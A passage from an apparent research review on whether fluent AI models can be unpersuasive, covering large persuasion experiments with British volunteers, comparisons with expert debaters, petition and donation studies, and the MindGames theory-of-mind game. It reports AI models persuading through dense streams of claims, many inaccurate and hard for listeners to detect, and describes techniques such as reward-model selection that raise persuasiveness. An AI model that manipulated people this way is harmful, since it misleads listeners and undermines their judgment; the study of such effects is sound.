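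Ilić and Gignac's results show how categories from human psychology can fail in this way. They expected their 12 tests to form four groups, as in a standard theory of human intelligence, but the data didn't fit. They had classed a European history test and a sentence-completion test called Winogrande as measures of reading. Across models, the history test correlated at 0.86 with Winogrande but at 0.94 with a knowledge test made up of questions on law, business ethics and philosophy.

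Social tests could have the same problem. A written test of emotional understanding might measure how well a model follows a complicated story, a skill that also helps on many other tests. Someone who saw the score rise as models improved could mistake better reading for better social understanding.

A test's format can make a model look either better or worse than people. Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, show a grid of patterns with one missing, and the participant has to work out what belongs in the gap. Haznitrama and colleagues found that GPT-5 chose the right answer in about 28% of the picture problems, while people in an earlier study got 81% right. The researchers then wrote a version with strings of characters instead of pictures, and GPT-5 got 54% right, compared with 43% for nine people.

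GPT-5 seems to reason much worse than people when tested with pictures alone, but better than people when tested with text. Its picture score probably reflects trouble seeing the patterns as well as trouble reasoning about them. A social test based on photographs of faces could similarly underestimate a model that understands a person's written messages well.

A model's score can also depend on whether it chooses an answer or writes one. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to write the missing string instead of choosing from eight options, its accuracy fell from 56% to 39%, while GPT-5's rose from 54% to 61%. Many social tests are multiple choice, but persuading someone in conversation requires writing a reply, so a model could recognise a tactful reply but be unable to write one.

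Models can also score high by remembering the answers. Kearns notes that test questions sometimes end up in training data, and that rewording a question or changing the names in it can sharply alter a model's performance. Famous social tests are especially vulnerable because psychologists and journalists have described them often. A model that has read many accounts of Maxi and his chocolate may give the right answer without working out what Maxi knows. New stories reduce this risk, but a model could still have learned the general pattern that the character looks where the object was originally.

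Requiring models to solve a problem as people do would also be a mistake. Some autistic people may pass theory-of-mind tests through slow, deliberate reasoning, and their correct answers still show that they can work out what someone believes. A model's method could differ even more from the usual one. The method matters for predicting whether the model can persuade the baker only if it stops working in an unfamiliar situation or a long conversation.

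Comparing which versions of a test are hardest for people and for models can help show whether they use different methods. Haznitrama and colleagues did this for the box game and a card-sorting test. People largely agreed on which versions were harder, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two people's results. Correlations with people's results were similar for GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79). The other eight models either showed little correlation with people or tended to do better where people did worse.

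For those eight models, the result of an easy version of a human test would not reliably predict results on harder versions. A model might handle a complicated deception in a story but miss a plain hint in a conversation, which few people would do. Researchers therefore need several social tests that differ in format and difficulty before concluding that a model has poor social skill.

Researchers should be careful about searching a leaderboard for the most uneven model, because extreme results are often partly luck. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked their models by the general factor after adjusting for other influences, only one model from the original top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of those in the top tenth kept their place. Researchers who pick the model with the widest gap between its verbal and social scores should retest it with new questions, and the gap will probably shrink.

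## Whether fluent models can be unpersuasive

The most direct test of whether a fluent model can be unpersuasive is to have models argue with thousands of volunteers and measure how much the volunteers' opinions change. The large experiments of this kind haven't produced a fluent model that persuades nobody, but they show what makes a fluent model more or less persuasive, and by how much.

### Size, training and prompts

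*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* draws on conversations with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The 707 statements were balanced between left and right. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

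Larger models persuaded people more. Each tenfold increase in pretraining computation added about 1.6 percentage points to a model's persuasive effect, and 1.8 among open models that the researchers had trained to chat in the same way. In June 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and others had already reported a logarithmic scaling law for political persuasion. The later results suggest that conversations gain more from scale than single written messages do.

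Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness. The researchers believe that the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are the same size and differ only in post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer version shifted people's opinions 3.5 points further, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

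The older version's overall effect was 8.6 points, so post-training seems to have changed persuasiveness by around 40%, even though both versions were fluent. The comparison is not tightly controlled, because outsiders can only estimate the size of either version and don't know what OpenAI changed. Still, it shows why a strong general factor across models of different sizes is weak evidence of what a developer can do with one model.

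The researchers also trained models to persuade. Supervised fine-tuning, in which open models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, made no significant difference. What worked better was adding a reward model, a separate program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model chose which one to send. This increased the open models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points on average. The smallest of them, Llama-3.1-8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o.

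The reward model chose among Llama's replies without changing Llama itself. Llama could therefore already write more persuasive replies than the ones it would normally have sent, but it could not reliably identify them. The reward model added only 0.6 points to the companies' own models, perhaps because their replies vary less, which leaves less to choose from.

Prompts also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6. Two strategies that depend more on understanding the listener did worse than the basic instruction to persuade: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on asking about people's experiences and listening to the answers.

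Giving the model information about the listener, such as their initial view and their reasons for it, added only 0.4 points on average. Most of a model's effect therefore seems to come from facts that would work on almost anyone, at least in political arguments. The result doesn't measure everything a model gains from tailoring its arguments, because a model without this information can still learn about a listener from what they type.

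### Claims and accuracy

The information prompt and the reward model both increased claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. "The city has 9,000 registered vans" counts as such a claim, but "everyone deserves clean air" does not. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The researchers estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among the companies' own models.

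Something besides the number of claims must also matter. In the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for a gain of about a third of a point, but the models gained 2.3 points. The reward model either selected unusually effective claims or also selected for something other than their number.

Persuasive models were also less accurate. An automatic checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of all claims accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, the information prompt lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Its claims were also accurate less often than the August version's, by about 12.5 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost 5 points without a significant change in persuasion.

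The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims, rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. For the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, the researchers estimate an effect of 15.9 points and about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. A developer who reversed these choices to make a model less persuasive might also make it more truthful.

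### Slowing a model down

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares models with skilled people. Its first three experiments, which began in October 2025, used ten British policy questions and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The listeners didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a program.

| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes | AI's lead |
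|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The AI led them by 4.6 points in the main analysis and by 6.0 when the researchers used only the AI conversations from the same experiment.

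Later, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw how far each of their conversations had moved the listener. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length. It normally answered in under a second and wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds and written 54 words. The constrained AI waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models don't follow word limits exactly, so the researchers adjusted the target each day to bring the overall average to 51. The replies ended up averaging 55 words.

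The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one and tied with the coached debaters. This is the clearest case so far of a deliberate change that lowers a fluent model's persuasiveness. But matching the coached debaters still meant moving people by nearly 10 points, about twice as far as ordinary members of the public did.

The constraint cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners seem to have been almost unable to tell when a persuader was wrong. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of inaccurate claims.

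The number of claims fell by 25 when the researchers made the AI's replies shorter and slower, so the missing claims may not explain its loss of 4.2 points. Short, slow replies also give listeners more time to think of objections. If the claims do matter, each might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

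The coached debaters are also hard to fit into this explanation. Coaching raised their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to between 4 and 5. They matched the constrained AI with fewer than half as many claims, so something else must have made up the difference, such as better choice of arguments or a more human manner. A cleaner test would keep the AI's replies long and fast but limit the number of claims in them.

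Listeners' ratings of their partners give some support to the role of information. The constraint lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much the listener had learned by nearly 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well the listener felt understood fell less, by about 7 points, although nobody had tried to reduce the model's empathy. The AI also seemed more human with the constraint than without it.

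All these people were paid to talk to strangers by text. An unpaid reader might not read 294 words about a charge on cars, in which case writing that much would give no advantage. The researchers also prevented copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for an answer. A campaigner with prepared paragraphs could make more claims than the debaters did. These differences might change how the AI compares with humans, but only people's willingness to read would affect how its two versions compare with each other.

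### Changing minds and getting people to act

These results concern attitudes, but a model that hardly changes people's attitudes may still change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults either to discuss one of eight real petitions with a model or to talk about something unrelated to politics. To sign, participants then had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

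Conversations with the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, but the versions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

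Both correlations are imprecise. With only 15 combinations, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which leaves little variation for attitudes to predict.

Of the individual strategies, the information prompt was one of the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. Other strategies had no significant effect on support, but each raised signing by more than 16 points. A tester who measured only attitudes might have wrongly concluded that these versions of the model, though fluent, were unpersuasive.

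Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely reason. The effect on attitudes was concentrated among people who hadn't supported the petition, and the effect on signing among those who already did. If the baker opposes the charge on cars, facts about air pollution may soften her view without making her want to sign. Her neighbour already supports the charge, so his view can't change much, but he may sign if the model helps him decide to do it now. Putting fewer facts in a model's replies might therefore protect the baker but do very little to protect her neighbour.

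The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured donations instead of signatures. Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, so information about the results of an action can move people to take it.

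People who talked to the AI also rated their conversation partner as more empathetic than people who talked to the canvassers did. They gave higher ratings on all 14 questions about how the conversation partner might have influenced them, including whether it had stirred their emotions or helped them plan to give. The researchers note that such uniform ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The ratings indicate how the AI came across, but they are weak evidence that it understood people better.

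Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. A model that seems persuasive on the day could seem almost unpersuasive in a later survey, although a signature or donation made on the day would still count.

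### A game that requires reading the listener

In an ordinary argument, a model can persuade people with facts and reasons that would work on nearly anyone. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which this approach fails.

A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals, each of which affects three things. For proposals about AI policy, these are safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener doesn't know four of them. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the listener, who values safety and fast development, currently prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if the persuader reveals all four unknown effects, the listener also learns that B increases speed and trust. A listener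 who values trust too will then choose B, and the persuader will lose the game.

In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find out what the listener knows and wants. In the revealed condition, this information is on the screen. The listener is a simple program that answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing and ignores rhetoric.

A persuader who reveals facts at random will sometimes win by luck. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two ruin the attempt and five are irrelevant. The chance of winning after *n* random disclosures, with repeats allowed, is

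P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the probability that both necessary facts have then come up. More disclosures raise the second probability but lower the first. P is highest at six disclosures, where it is 0.221 × 0.340, or about 7.5%. The researchers used a more generous 10% as their standard for chance.

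In the hidden condition, people won 29% of games and OpenAI's o1-preview won about 18%, which was not reliably better than chance. In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%. The model could work out which facts would persuade a given listener, but it rarely asked the questions it needed to find out about that listener. It typically revealed two or more facts in its first message, while people usually began by asking questions.

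Small changes to the game helped o1-preview a great deal. It won 60% of the time when the researchers showed it an example of a successful game, and 80% when they made it choose, at each turn, between asking a question and revealing a fact. They ran only 20 games of each type, so the percentages are rough, but the results suggest that o1-preview could ask questions and use the answers, and usually didn't in free conversation. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences made no such difference, so o1-preview needed more than a reminder.

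In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a newer OpenAI model, and then replaced the program with human listeners. Some listeners played a role with preferences the researchers had assigned, while others used their own.

| Listener | Condition | Human persuaders won | o3 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
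| Program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person playing a role | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own preferences | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with own preferences | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

o3's 6% result is the closest evidence here that a fluent model can be unpersuasive. o3 wrote good English and could calculate which facts it needed, but it almost never persuaded a listener who volunteered nothing. When the listeners were people, it did at least as well as the human persuaders in every condition, though its lead in the hidden conditions was small enough to be due to chance.

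In the hidden role-playing games, o3 still averaged only 0.4 questions per game about what the listener knew or wanted, and it revealed an average of 4.4 facts. Moore and colleagues calculated that, after the same disclosures, the programmed listener would have chosen o3's proposal only 2% of the time, compared with 51% for the real listeners.

Part of the explanation is that people are more obliging than the program. They volunteer what they care about, and when two proposals suited them equally well, they could go along with the persuader, whereas the program always kept its first choice. People with assigned preferences never chose worse than the program would have, so o3 wasn't simply tricking them. o3 may also have changed what listeners valued when they had their own preferences. In one such conversation, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

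The samples were small, and the 94% figure came from only 18 games. The researchers also had to discard many games because listeners' first choices didn't match their own preferences. But the general result fits the weak effects of personalisation in the larger experiments. A model can be poor at finding out what someone thinks and still persuade them, whereas a developer of a safe, fluent model would want the reverse dissociation.

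o3 dates from April 2025, and later models may have learned to ask. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested newer ones on a related task. The model had to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, for example by sending Anne out of the kitchen before moving the apple. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its success depended more on the setting than theirs did.

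Slater and colleagues also turned each task into questions about what the characters believed. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer questions. A model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would then succeed at about 33% of the actions. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so the gap between knowing what someone believes and using that knowledge may be closing. But the tasks didn't require GPT-5 to discover someone's preferences, which o1-preview and o3 failed to do.

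### Training a model to persuade less

Researchers who deliberately train models to change their persuasiveness have nearly always tried to increase it. Several of these attempts have worked with little effect on other abilities. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) trained three open models on 3,000 examples to choose better persuasion strategies. Persuasion success rose by around 10%, while each model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, changed by less than half a point.

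Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to reward models for how far they moved a listener in the desired direction. A model with 3 billion parameters became about as persuasive as much larger ones. However, the listener was another language model, and the same arguments may not persuade people.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that supervised training on persuasive arguments raised an 8-billion-parameter model's effect on attitudes by a moderate 0.30 standard deviations. In the British experiments, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations made no significant difference. The two studies started from different models, and the one that improved had earlier been trained on conspiracy material, which may have left more room for improvement.

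These results show that a model's persuasiveness can change while its size stays fixed and, in one case, while its exam scores stay fixed too. They don't show that persuasiveness can be lowered as easily as it can be raised. Published attempts to train a model to be less persuasive, and then check that it still writes well, are hard to find. The nearest common practice is training a model to refuse, but that reduces how often it tries to persuade people.

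In a simple experiment, the reward model that picks the most persuasive of 12 replies could pick the least persuasive instead. If the replies' persuasiveness is spread evenly around the average, this should lower persuasiveness by about as much as picking the best reply raises it. The small Llama model would then fall from about 6 points to about 3, while still writing every word itself. Researchers would have to exclude rude, confused or off-topic replies, since choosing those would lower persuasiveness by making the writing worse. They could also train the model to produce unpersuasive replies directly, by reversing Cheng and You's reward and adding a second reward for good writing.

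A fall from 6 points to 3 would be useful evidence of a dissociation but a weak safeguard. A user could undo the selection by generating 12 replies and choosing the most persuasive. If the developer had instead trained the model to produce the weak replies, someone might retrain it to be persuasive. The same experiment would also have to measure petition signing or donations, in case the model could still influence behaviour after losing its power to change attitudes.

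### How these levers compare with the human causes

Prompts are the closest equivalent in models to human motivation, because they change how well a model persuades without changing its abilities. In MindGames, o1-preview's failure to ask questions was partly a matter of prompting rather than ability.

The reward model resembles experience because it was trained on how much tens of thousands of listeners changed their views after particular replies, information that pretraining text mostly leaves out. The solicitor who has never faced a jury lacks the same information. Neither the solicitor nor the small Llama model needs to write better sentences, and both could improve by learning which of their sentences persuade people. Lack of experience is the human cause that most closely matches something researchers have changed in a model with a measurable effect on real listeners.

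A body limits how fast people can type or talk, and no debater could write 294 words in a second. The model has an advantage here because it has no body. When the researchers slowed it to a human pace, most of its lead over the debaters disappeared. Differences in typing speed might explain a little of why some articulate people are more persuasive than others in a chat window, but psychologists who study social difficulties have had other causes in mind.

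The role of emotion remains largely untested. The constrained AI made listeners feel less understood, but the researchers had changed its pace and length rather than any emotion-like state inside the model.

Of the possible ways to make a fluent model unpersuasive, removing its social understanding, the counterpart of damage to a separate system in the brain, has the least support from these results. o3 persuaded people while asking them almost no questions, and detailed information about listeners added less than half a point to persuasion in the British experiments. A model that lost its ability to track beliefs might therefore keep most of its effect on attitudes, because it could still supply facts. It would probably lose more of that effect with a guarded listener who wanted a particular worry answered, but few volunteers in these experiments were like that.
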